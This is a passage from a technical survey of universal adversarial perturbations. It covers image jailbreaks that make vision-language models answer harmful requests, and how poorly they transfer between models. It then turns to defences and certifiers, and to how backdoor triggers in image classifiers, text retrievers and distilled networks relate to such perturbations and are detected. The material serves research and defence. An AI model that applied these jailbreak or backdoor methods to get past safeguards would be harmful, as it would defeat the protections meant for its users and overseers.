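The clearest failures to transfer come from images optimised to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open-weight models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. "Universal" here means that one image works with many different text requests. The attacker optimises the whole image, rather than a faint pattern to add to many photographs.

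An image optimised on one model always worked on that model, usually within 500 gradient steps, but did not work on any other. This was true even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and safety training made no difference. Optimising one image on eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it on one. The resulting image worked on all eight models but on none outside the group.

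Schaeffer and colleagues then tried cases where transfer should be easier. They attacked one of four models that had identical starting weights; the other three had been trained on extra data. Another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three models, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training also weakened the attack. When an image made for a model after one pass through its training data was used on the same model after three passes, the score was only about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

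Transfer was strong, with scores near the maximum, only from a group of eight models closely related to the target. Even transfer from this group failed when the target differed only in that its training was split into two stages.

Jailbreaking makes very different demands on a pattern than the CLIP and driving attacks do, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. To disrupt a caption, a pattern only has to move the embedding somewhere else, and a driving patch only has to change a choice between a few actions. A jailbreak image has to make the language model write a long and specific kind of answer, which is closer to making an unrelated classifier output "sea lion".

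Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transfer is impossible, and a later attack achieved it. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the surrogate, and reports much better transfer after restricting the image and replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with a smoother one.

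## Defences and the attacks that test them

A network trained to resist some universal perturbations can still be fooled by others, so a fair test of a defence computes a new perturbation on the defended network. If the attacker also uses knowledge of how the defence works to design the attack, the attack is called adaptive.

### Fine-tuning on a fixed pool

In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend VGG-F by training it further with a pool of ten universal perturbations. They made five more passes over the data, and each image had an even chance of staying unchanged or getting a pattern from the pool. They scaled the pattern for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because adding it at full size led to more overfitting.

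A new perturbation computed for the fine-tuned network, with the usual size limit of 10, fooled it on 76.2% of validation images, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. A second round of fine-tuning, with ten new patterns, raised the rate to 80.0%, and further rounds never lowered it below 76.2%.

A fixed pool fails because ten patterns are a tiny sample of those the algorithm can produce, and they stay the same while the network's weights change. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen also give overfitting to a fixed set of perturbations as the probable cause. The second round may have done worse because the network was trained only on the new pool and so could lose its resistance to the first pool.

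### One perturbation for all inputs

The alternative is to update the perturbation during training. If $w$ stands for the network's weights, the defender wants to solve

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_w(x_i + v,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's best universal perturbation for the current weights, and the outer minimum is the defender's best response. Ordinary adversarial training puts the maximum inside the sum, so that each image gets its own worst perturbation:

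$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|v_i\| \le \varepsilon} L_w(x_i + v_i,\, y_i).$$

Ordinary adversarial training minimises an upper bound on the universal loss, because the best per-image attack is never weaker than the best universal one, but this bound may be far above the universal loss. For example, suppose one image has a loss of 4 under perturbation $p$ and 0 under perturbation $q$, while a second image has a loss of 0 under $p$ and 4 under $q$. An attacker who can choose between $p$ and $q$ separately for each image gets an average loss of 4, while one who must use the same perturbation for both gets 2.

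The first problem is hard to solve directly because a good universal perturbation takes many images and steps to compute, and it goes out of date as soon as the weights change. Researchers have found several ways round this.

### A growing pool and a shared perturbation

Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, treat training as a game between a classifier and an attacker. They use fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. They train the network on the original images and on copies perturbed with all earlier patterns. After 5,000 training steps, they compute a new pattern for the current network, add it to the pool and continue training. The pool needs little memory, since each pattern takes no more than one image. Storing all the earlier networks would take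 a lot of memory, so they train a single network to approximate the average of those networks.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16, the network was slightly less accurate on clean images than one with ordinary training, but more accurate than one with per-image adversarial training. It also did best of the three against a newly computed universal perturbation.

Mummadi and colleagues instead compute new perturbations for every batch, but make them only partly universal. They split the batch into groups of $s$ images and use a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find one perturbation for each group. With $s = 1$ this is ordinary adversarial training. Doubling $s$ either tightens the upper bound on the universal loss or leaves it unchanged. Larger groups don't require more computation, because each step needs one gradient per image regardless of group size.

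In tests on CIFAR-10, a pass over the data took 189 seconds with either shared or ordinary adversarial training. It took 3,118 seconds with the 2016 defence and 3,840 with fictitious play.

They measured robustness by the smallest limit at which they could find a universal perturbation that made the network misclassify 75% of images. A higher limit indicates a more robust network, though a stronger attack might succeed at a lower one. The table gives their results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a wide ResNet on 200 ImageNet classes.

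| Data | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Limit needed to cause 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, no loss of accuracy | 93.3 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, more robust | 90 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 77.6 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, no loss of accuracy | 77.6 | 15.0 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, more robust | 72.7 | 25.6 |

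A perturbation of 25 or 44 is clearly visible. Ordinary adversarial training was only about 5 units behind shared training at the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both methods did better than the 2016 defence and fictitious play. Mummadi and colleagues computed every attack on the defended network itself, and the ranking stayed the same when they switched to the 2016 attack algorithm.

### Updating the weights and the perturbation together

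Shafahi and colleagues keep a single $v$ throughout training. For each batch, they take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss, then one sign step on $v$ to raise it. Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated so gradually could keep up with the changing weights. This is less of a worry because each sign step moves every entry of $v$ by the full ε before clipping, so an entry can go from one end of its range to the other in two steps.

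This universal adversarial training takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes both gradients in the same backward pass and adds almost no time. Shafahi and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8. Both versions had a clean accuracy of 93.5%. Under a new universal perturbation, accuracy fell to 91.8% for the full version and 86.1% for the faster one. The accuracy of a network with ordinary training fell from 95.2% to 9.2%.

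On ImageNet, the version of universal training that uses less compute gave much less protection than the full version. With a limit of 10, a universal perturbation cut the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet from 56.4% to 3.9%. An AlexNet with full universal training fell from 49.5% to 42.0%, and one trained with the lower-compute version fell from 48.4% to 28.3%. Both versions lowered accuracy on clean images by seven or eight points. A ResNet-101 with full universal training still classified 74.4% of perturbed images correctly, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary one.

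Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that one pattern doesn't harm all classes equally. When they attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell for every class except "bird". Training against that pattern would do little to defend the network on bird images. They therefore keep a separate pattern for each class during training, when the labels are known. An attacker couldn't use such patterns in the same way, because choosing the right one requires knowing the image's class. The method updates the weights and all the patterns from the same backward pass, so it should need little more computation than ordinary training.

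They compared the methods on a wide ResNet with a limit of 8. Each cell gives the clean accuracy, then the accuracy under a new universal perturbation, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 / 20.2 | 81.9 / 5.4 |
| Per-image adversarial (PGD) | 86.8 / 86.1 | 60.5 / 59.8 |
| Universal adversarial | 94.4 / 89.8 | 76.0 / 71.8 |
| Class-wise universal | 94.9 / 94.8 | 77.1 / 74.0 |

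Class-wise training gives the highest accuracy under attack on both datasets and loses the least accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it leads Benz and colleagues' own version of universal training by five points, but Shafahi and colleagues' published result by only three. On ten ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy under attack from 81.3% to 90.4%, although an ordinary network was more accurate on clean images, at 97.6% against 91.0%.

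Benz and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 network almost immune because the attack lowers its accuracy by only 0.1 points. This holds for the attack they used, which trained one pattern for 2,000 steps. A different attack might find a more damaging pattern, and testing more attacks can't rule that out.

### Rectifying the image or the features

Other defences leave the classifier's weights unchanged and try to remove the perturbation. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, put a second network, the perturbation rectifying network, in front of the classifier. They train it on clean images and on images with attack-computed or synthetic perturbations, so that the classifier gives a rectified image the same label as the clean original.

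*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains that every test image first goes through the rectifier. A separate detector then examines the difference between the rectifier's input and output, which should contain the perturbation if there is one. The classifier labels the rectified image only if the detector finds a perturbation.

The rectifier failed even without an adaptive attack. Mopuri and colleagues ran its published code on GoogLeNet and found that the rectifier stopped perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, on which it had been trained, but did very poorly against one of their own GD-UAP patterns. Several simple transformations of the input worked better. The rectifier, a network placed in front of the classifier, has the same weakness as the classifier trained on a fixed pool of perturbations in 2016.

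The rectifier and classifier together form a deeper network, so an attacker who knows about the rectifier can also compute gradients through both and train $v$ against the combination. Akhtar and colleagues suggest keeping the rectifier and detector secret to prevent such counterattacks. Mummadi and colleagues object that the defence then assumes an attacker who is unaware of it, and say it is unclear whether it would survive a stronger attacker. Shafahi and colleagues are more pessimistic, because informed attackers had already defeated similar cleaning methods for per-image perturbations.

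*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019), by Borkar and colleagues, proposes repairing features inside the network, which avoids having to reconstruct a clean image. The method selects the features most vulnerable to universal perturbations and passes them through added units trained to restore them. But an attacker who knows about the defence can still compute gradients through these units, so good results against patterns computed for the original network would be weak evidence that the defence stops patterns computed for the repaired one.

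### Why checking each input alone is too pessimistic

A certifier proves that no perturbation within the limit can push accuracy below some level, so its result also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Most certifiers check one input at a time, which gives a valid guarantee against universal perturbations but often a much weaker one than necessary.

Consider two inputs and a perturbation that is a single number $v$ between −2 and 2. The margin of an input is the logit of its correct class minus the highest other logit, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. Let the margins be

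$$m_1(v) = 1 + v, \qquad m_2(v) = 1 - v.$$

The first input fails at $v = -2$, where its margin is −1, and the second fails at $v = 2$. A certifier that checks them separately finds a harmful perturbation for each, so it can't guarantee any accuracy above zero. But the two margins always add up to 2, so they can't both be negative. The classifier therefore gets at least one of the two inputs right under any universal perturbation, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%.

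The margins of a real network aren't linear. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, which introduced the first certifier for this problem, replace each one with a linear function of $v$ that is never above the true margin within the limit:

$$m_{i,j}(x_i + v) \ge a_{i,j}^\top v + b_{i,j}.$$

Here $i$ is the input and $j$ is a wrong class. An exact optimisation program then searches for the single $v$ for which the fewest inputs have all their lower bounds positive. This search is feasible because the number of yes-or-no variables depends on the number of inputs and classes, not on the number of neurons.

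The guarantee applies only to the inputs in the batch, but a further proof extends it to new ones. For a small network on MNIST with a limit of 6, a batch of 1,000 digits was enough to conclude, with at least 90% confidence, that accuracy on new digits stays above 84.73% under any universal perturbation.

### Certifiers since 2023

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, improve the linear bounds used in certification. A ReLU allows a choice of lower bounds, because $\alpha z$ is at most $\max(z, 0)$ for every slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Earlier certifiers chose the slopes for each input separately. Banerjee and Singh's system, RACoon, chooses them for several inputs together, to prove that no single perturbation fools all of those inputs.

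For $n$ inputs with lower bounds $a_i + L_i^\top v$, it maximises

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i a_i - \varepsilon \sum_{j} \Big| \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i L_{i,j} \Big|,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $j$ now runs over the pixel values. If $G$ is positive, no perturbation within the limit can fool the network on all $n$ inputs. In the example above, $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, $L_1 = 1$, $L_2 = -1$ and ε = 2. Putting all the weight on one input gives $G = 1 - 2 = -1$, which proves nothing. Splitting it equally makes the two slopes cancel, so $G = 1$. The method gains most when inputs are vulnerable in opposite directions.

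The table compares the percentage of images that three methods can guarantee under the worst universal perturbation. The limits are on the 0 to 255 scale. COLT, DiffAI and IBP train networks to be easier to certify.

| Data and network | Training | Limit | Each input alone | Zeng and colleagues | Banerjee and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSmall | Ordinary | 20 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 |
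| MNIST, ConvSmall | COLT | 38 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | DiffAI | 51 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | Ordinary | 1 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | PGD | 3 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, IBPSmall | IBP | 6 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | DiffAI | 3 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

Each run covers 20 digits or 10 CIFAR-10 images and takes less than 12 seconds. These networks are all small and convolutional, and Banerjee and Singh say that their method, like other deterministic certifiers, doesn't scale to networks trained on ImageNet. It therefore can't provide guarantees for the networks and the perturbation limit of 10 used in most tests of attacks.

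Suresh, Banerjee and Singh followed this in 2024 with RABBit, which uses branch and bound. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, such as one where a particular ReLU is active and one where it isn't, and bounds each case separately. That ReLU is exactly linear within each case, so the bounds are tighter. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) proposes splitting on the difference between a neuron's values on two inputs, instead of on each value separately. That method is for global robustness, a different property, so its benefit for universal perturbations is still unknown.

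### How far certificates fall short of attacks

For networks trained against attacks, the accuracy that can be guaranteed is much lower than the accuracy measured under attack. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, tried to certify several such defences on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8. They could guarantee an accuracy of 1.51% for class-wise universal training, 0.87% for universal training and none for per-image adversarial training.

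The 1.51% figure is a lower bound, and an attack that cuts accuracy that far may not exist. The certifier's bounds are loose, so it can fail to certify images that are in fact safe. Xu and Singh also certify only five images at a time, so the worst perturbation can differ from one group to the next, which lowers the figure further. For class-wise training, the true accuracy under the worst universal perturbation is somewhere between 1.51% and the 94.8% that Benz and colleagues measured, but nobody knows where.

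Zeng and colleagues report a similar gap for a network with ordinary training. At a limit of 16, they could certify only 0.33% of images, yet three strong universal attacks lowered its accuracy by at most 0.41 points. They label this experiment CIFAR-10, but a clean accuracy of 99% and such resistance in an undefended network suggest that the data were MNIST digits. Networks with universal or per-image adversarial training had certified rates between 24% and 31%. Training with interval bounds raised the rate to 95.7%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged.

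### Training for a guarantee

Interval bound propagation (IBP) represents each pixel value as a range, such as 110 to 130, and calculates the range of every neuron layer by layer. At the output, the loss compares the lowest possible logit of the correct class with the highest possible logits of the other classes. Training on this loss produces networks that are easy to certify. However, the ranges widen from layer to layer and include outputs that no real perturbation can cause, and training against those outputs reduces the network's accuracy.

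CITRUS, the method of Xu and Singh, reduces this loss for universal perturbations:

1. Compute a per-image perturbation $v_i$ for each image $x_i$ in the batch.
2. Add to $x_i$ the perturbations computed for the other images, but not its own.
3. Draw a small box around each of these perturbed images, propagate it through the network and add up the interval losses.

The perturbation $v_i$ is left out because a universal attacker has no use for one that fools the network only on $x_i$. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, including it lowered clean accuracy from 63.1% to 50.2% and raised the certified rate by only 0.2 points.

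The table compares CITRUS on a seven-layer network with the per-image method that had the highest certified rate in each case. Each cell gives two percentages, the clean accuracy and then the share of images certified against a universal perturbation.

| Data | Limit | Best per-image method | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77 | 98.8 / 95.4 | 99.0 / 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 79.8 / 66.6 | 83.5 / 67.0 |
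| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 52.4 / 41.6 | 63.1 / 39.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 29.0 / 24.7 | 35.6 / 26.3 |

CITRUS mostly improves clean accuracy, while its guarantees are about as strong as before. At a limit of 8 on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is still about 32 points lower than that of class-wise universal training, though its guarantee covers two images in five. Its training time also grows with the square of the batch size, because it combines each image with every other image's perturbation.

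### Whether per-image adversarial training is enough

A network that resists every per-image perturbation within a limit also resists every universal one within that limit. In tests on CIFAR-10, universal perturbations lowered the accuracy of two networks trained with PGD by only 1.2 points in Shafahi and colleagues' test and 0.7 in Benz and colleagues'. The attack used in training has to be strong, though. When a network was trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method, a universal perturbation lowered its accuracy from 91.4% to 51.0%.

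By contrast, Pérolat and colleagues concluded that standard adversarial training gives no robustness to universal perturbations. They attributed this to their limit of 16, which is large for a network trained on per-image perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues got good results at still larger limits, but they started from a trained network and tried many training limits, from 2 to 26. Per-image training therefore seems able to protect against large universal perturbations if it is tuned for them.

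In Benz and colleagues' comparison, PGD training lowered accuracy on clean images by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, while universal training lowered it by about 2 and 6. On CIFAR-100, the PGD-trained network was less accurate on clean images than the universally trained one was under attack. PGD training also takes about four times as much computation. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that no network could resist per-image perturbations on the full ImageNet with a limit of 10, the usual size, so per-image training wasn't an option there at that size.

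Training a network against universal perturbations doesn't protect it from per-image attacks. Shafahi and colleagues' best network on CIFAR-10 kept only 17.2% accuracy against a per-image PGD attack, and a version trained using Adam to update the universal perturbation $v$ kept 2.6%.

Mummadi and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained a network to segment street scenes. Their attacks tried to make it output a scene of the attacker's choice. A universal attack needed a perturbation limit of 19.9 against the undefended network, 62.5 after per-image training and 111.7 after shared training. A per-image attack needed 11 after per-image training but only 5.9 after shared training. They suggest that a per-image perturbation can erase structure already in the picture, such as the edge of a windowsill, while a universal one can only add structure. Shared training would then teach the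 network to ignore added structure but do little to stop an attacker from erasing existing structure.

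## Universal perturbations and backdoor triggers

A universal perturbation exploits a weakness that ordinary training leaves in a network. An attacker who can interfere with the training can instead create a weakness, called a backdoor. The network then behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes it output a label the attacker chose. For example, a face-recognition network might identify anyone with a certain symbol near their face as Bill Gates.

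Like a universal perturbation, a backdoor trigger is a fixed pattern that changes a classifier's prediction on most inputs. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gave two reasons for distinguishing backdoors from adversarial attacks. The first was that an adversarial change made for one image doesn't work on others, but universal perturbations do, and they had been known since 2016. The second reason, that only a backdoor attack alters the network, still holds.

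| | Targeted universal perturbation | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Ordinary training | Tampering with the training or the weights |
| Usual form | A faint change to every pixel | A small visible patch, or a faint pattern |
| Share of images sent to the chosen label | 49% to 75% on five ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10 | Over 97% on four networks in *Neural Cleanse* |
| Effect on other networks | Changes many labels, but rarely to the chosen one | Should have none on a clean network |
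| What removes it | Universal adversarial training | Training the network to ignore the trigger |

The triggers in the table were white squares covering about 1% of the image, and the backdoors lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 2.6 points. Success rates should be high because the attacker trains the network to respond to the pattern instead of searching for one that works.

Removing a backdoor is much easier for a defender who knows the trigger. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained these four networks and two others on a set of images, some of which carried a reconstructed trigger but had the correct label. The original trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less on all six networks. Retraining on clean images alone left it above 93% on the four networks with white-square triggers.

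### Searching a network for its trigger

*Neural Cleanse* reconstructs triggers from a suspect network and a set of clean images. For each label $t$, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask $m$ that turn an image $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta,$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and a value of 0 leaves it alone. The search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, L(x', t) + \lambda\|m\|_1.$$

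The first term is low when the network gives the altered images the label $t$. The second is proportional to the sum of the mask values, which is 16 for a solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels. The method adjusts λ to keep the pattern working on more than 99% of the images.

Compare the problem that Park and colleagues solved to get their targeted universal perturbations:

$$\min_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L(x+v,\,t).$$

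Park and colleagues and *Neural Cleanse* use the same loss and apply one pattern to all images. Park and colleagues fix the pattern's size and maximise its success rate, while *Neural Cleanse* fixes the success rate and minimises the size. *Neural Cleanse* measures size with a mask, which penalises the area changed, whereas Park and colleagues use a norm limit, which penalises the amount of change. *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of backdoor forensics, describes trigger reconstruction as a search for "universal input perturbations" that lead to a target class.

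The search can therefore return a pattern for every label, whether or not anyone has tampered with the network. To detect a backdoor, the defender has to notice that one label needs an unusually small pattern. Suppose the search on a network with ten classes gives these invented mask sizes:

| Airplane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
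| 50 | 54 | 47 | 40 | 57 | 44 | 52 | 60 | 65 | 12 |

The median is 51. The distances from it are 1, 3, 4, 11, 6, 7, 1, 9, 14 and 39, and their median is 6.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 9.64, which estimates the standard deviation if the data are bell-shaped. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this number, so the index for "truck" is 39/9.64, or about 4.0. *Neural Cleanse* flags any class whose size is below the median and whose index is above 2, which here means any size below about 31.7.

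Now suppose the network is clean, but "truck" is an easy label to reach and needs a pattern of size only 30. With the same median and spread, the index is 2.2, and the test raises a false alarm. If someone had instead planted a larger trigger, and the search returned a size of 35, the index would be 1.7 and the test would miss it.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method still ran into both problems. On a traffic-sign network with images of 32 by 32 pixels, it missed white squares larger than about 14 by 14. On a backdoored network that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the backdoor's target label but also 23 others. Chance alone would produce roughly that many, since a bell curve puts about 29 of 1,283 values that far below the middle. However, the clean version of the network had no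 such outliers.

### Patterns that occur in clean networks

False alarms were common in larger trials. In TrojAI, a competition run by the US research agency IARPA, teams try to identify the backdoored networks in a large collection. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, report that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in one round had natural patterns that were hard to tell from planted ones. The planted triggers covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When the scanner ABS searched for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the clean networks.

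Many natural patterns contain features of the target class. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made one clean ImageNet network classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that *Neural Cleanse* could produce a highly successful pattern for any class on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and linked this to universal perturbations. Its pattern for "airplane" on CIFAR-10 looks like an airplane, and Park and colleagues' targeted patterns similarly contain birds and cars.

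*EX-RAY* uses this resemblance to separate the two kinds of pattern. It first finds a small set of internal neurons that distinguish the two classes, so that swapping their activations also swaps the labels. It then does the same for images with and without the pattern. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern probably consists of ordinary class features and the alarm is false. This removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, but it also raised the share of missed backdoors by up to 30%, which is a serious drawback for a security check.

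Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary networks from public collections for natural patterns and found 315, with at least one in every network. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made a clean VGG-16 give the same label to 93.8% of ImageNet's validation images. A planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image.

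The total of 315 depends on a broad definition, which includes small patches, changes of colour style, and patterns that replace half of the picture with part of another object. These half-picture patterns succeeded 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10 networks, but few people would call a network defective for answering "airplane" when half of the picture shows part of an airplane. Tao and colleagues treat universal perturbations as a narrower category because they must be faint and, by their account, have no chosen target. Some universal perturbations are targeted, however, so the real difference between the categories is which changes to the picture they allow.

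Patterns computed jointly on three CIFAR-10 networks usually succeeded on more than 70% of images when tested on five other networks. Tao and colleagues conclude that natural patterns come mainly from the training data. Transfer between architectures fits that explanation, but all eight networks were trained on the same dataset, so this test couldn't show the effect of changing the data.

Defences against planted triggers had little effect on natural ones. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, hardly helped, presumably because natural patterns activate the same neurons as ordinary classification. Retraining on newly computed patch patterns worked better, reducing the success rate of a new patch from 95.0% to 26.9% while lowering accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. This method is similar to universal adversarial training but uses patches instead of faint noise.

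The false-alarm problem also affects newer models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) ran *Neural Cleanse* on clean and backdoored versions of CLIP and got patterns with success rates above 99% from both, so the success rate can't be used to tell them apart. The mask sizes differed, from 575 to 4,896 for the backdoored classes against 9,875 for the class tested in the clean model. But even that clean class had a much smaller mask than the others, so a detector might flag it as an outlier.

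### Perturbations as triggers and as detectors

Some attackers start from a universal perturbation and train the network to respond to it more strongly. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) repeats the usual argument that strengthening an existing flaw is easier than creating a new one. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes an early version by Zhong and colleagues, and reports that a similar trigger was harder for two existing defences to detect. It adds that such triggers work only on digital images, not on physical objects. The triggers also aren't always faint during an attack. *Silent Killer* (2023) describes an earlier attack that kept its changes to the training images within 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, but had to raise the limit to 48 when using the trigger.

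Defenders can use universal perturbations too. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) computes a targeted perturbation for each class with a version of the 2016 algorithm, then refines it to concentrate on the most important pixels. For one backdoored network, the refined pattern had a size of 4.5 for the attacker's class and an average of 53.8 for the other nine. The paper argues that *Neural Cleanse* can mistake a class feature for the trigger when the two are similar in size. Another problem is that *Neural Cleanse* starts from random values, which may be very different from the triggers of more advanced attacks.

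In total, their method detected 171 of 175 backdoored networks, with no false alarms on 65 clean ones. *Neural Cleanse* detected 148 of the same 175. Most of the difference comes from one attack whose trigger changes with the image, where their method detected all 15 backdoored networks and *Neural Cleanse* detected none. To save time, Xu and colleagues suggest reusing a perturbation on networks with a similar architecture. But a perturbation computed on one network can't reflect a backdoor in another, so only the refinement could reveal that backdoor.

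*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) checks each incoming image instead of the network. It adds a universal perturbation to the image, which should change the label unless a backdoor trigger is forcing it. The method flags any image that keeps its label, so it also wrongly flags every clean image that the perturbation fails to fool. With a fooling rate of 90%, it would flag one clean image in ten.

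A more direct way to separate a backdoor from a natural weakness is to try the same pattern on a clean network. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) adapts trigger reconstruction in this way for text retrievers, which turn a question into a vector in order to find relevant documents. The search looks for an addition $u$ to the questions that maximises, on average,

$$D_{\text{suspect}}(x,u) - 0.5\,D_{\text{clean}}(x,u),$$

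where $D$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the question's vectors with and without $u$. An addition that scores 0.8 on the suspect model and 0.7 on the clean one gets 0.45. One that scores 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.55, so the search prefers it although it disturbs the suspect model less. The defender needs a trustworthy clean model for this, which someone who downloaded the only available version may not have.

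### BackWeak and the test on clean networks

Researchers who publish a backdoor attack usually have a clean network to compare with. Wang and Zhao (2025) used such a comparison in *BackWeak* to re-examine attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and hopes that students trained from it inherit the backdoor, even if their training images are clean.

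To test an attack's trigger, they add it to inputs of clean teachers and clean students and measure how much it raises the share of images that get the target label. They call the trigger weak if the increase is at most about 10 percentage points. A trigger with a much larger effect on these clean models is already a targeted universal perturbation, even without a backdoor.

The table compares ADBA, a 2021 attack, with Wang and Zhao's own attack, both on CIFAR-10 with standard distillation. It gives the percentage of images from other classes that received the target label.

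| Network | ADBA trigger, clean network | ADBA trigger, after the attack | BackWeak trigger, clean network | BackWeak trigger, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (teacher) | 94.4 | 97.6 | 4.9 | 100.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 (student) | 95.6 | 91.6 | 3.7 | 97.5 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 (student) | 95.3 | 94.3 | 3.4 | 93.1 |
| DenseNet-121 (student) | 96.4 | 95.6 | 3.6 | 99.2 |

All three students of the backdoored ADBA teacher were slightly harder to fool than clean students. Across three kinds of distillation, this happened in six of nine cases. The backdoor did essentially nothing to help the attack succeed on students, and it lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90.6% to 73.8%.

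On a set of 50 ImageNet classes, ADBA failed in another way. Its trigger fooled a clean teacher on only 1.2% of images, so it wasn't a universal perturbation there. After the attack, the trigger fooled the teacher on 90.1% of images, but it raised the share with the target label by only 17.6 points. The teacher must have been giving that label to more than 70% of images without the trigger, and its accuracy had fallen to 27.3%. Wang and Zhao wrote their own version of ADBA because its code isn't public, and they limited the trigger's strength. Some of the damage may come from those choices.

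They also examined SCAR, a 2025 attack whose trigger is meant to stay inactive in the teacher and activate in the student. They tested a simplified version, which computes a strong pattern and then trains the teacher to ignore it. The next table shows the pattern's effect on a clean teacher and on MobileNet-V2 students of the altered teacher.

| Size limit | Increase in target label on clean teacher (points) | Success on students (%) |
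|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 | 4.5 to 4.9 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 29.9 to 34.0 |
| 24 | 88.0 | 61.2 to 68.5 |
| 32 | 89.8 | 84.2 to 88.1 |

The students become vulnerable only at limits where the pattern already works on a clean network. Wang and Zhao conclude that SCAR hides a universal perturbation in the teacher instead of planting a backdoor. In effect, SCAR gives the teacher a defence against one pattern, which its students don't inherit. This account of the simplified attack is convincing. But Wang and Zhao didn't run the full version of SCAR, which takes about 20 hours on one graphics card, so their account of that version remains an inference.

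A high success rate after tampering is thus weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same trigger fails on clean networks with the same architecture and training data. The difference between the two rates is a better measure of what the tampering achieved. By that standard, BackWeak's own backdoor is real, and so is a variant whose trigger is a white 5-by-5-pixel square. The square raised the target label's share by only 0.6 percentage points on a clean teacher, but it succeeded on 75% to 91% of images when tested on students of the backdoored teacher.

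The 10-point threshold is a convention, and a trigger can succeed partly because of a natural weakness and partly because of a planted one. When Wang and Zhao allowed a stronger pattern on the ImageNet classes, its effect on a clean teacher rose from 6.7 to 21.3 points. Its success on students rose much more, from 42.8% to 88.8% with standard distillation. A natural weakness seems to make a planted one easier to pass on to students.

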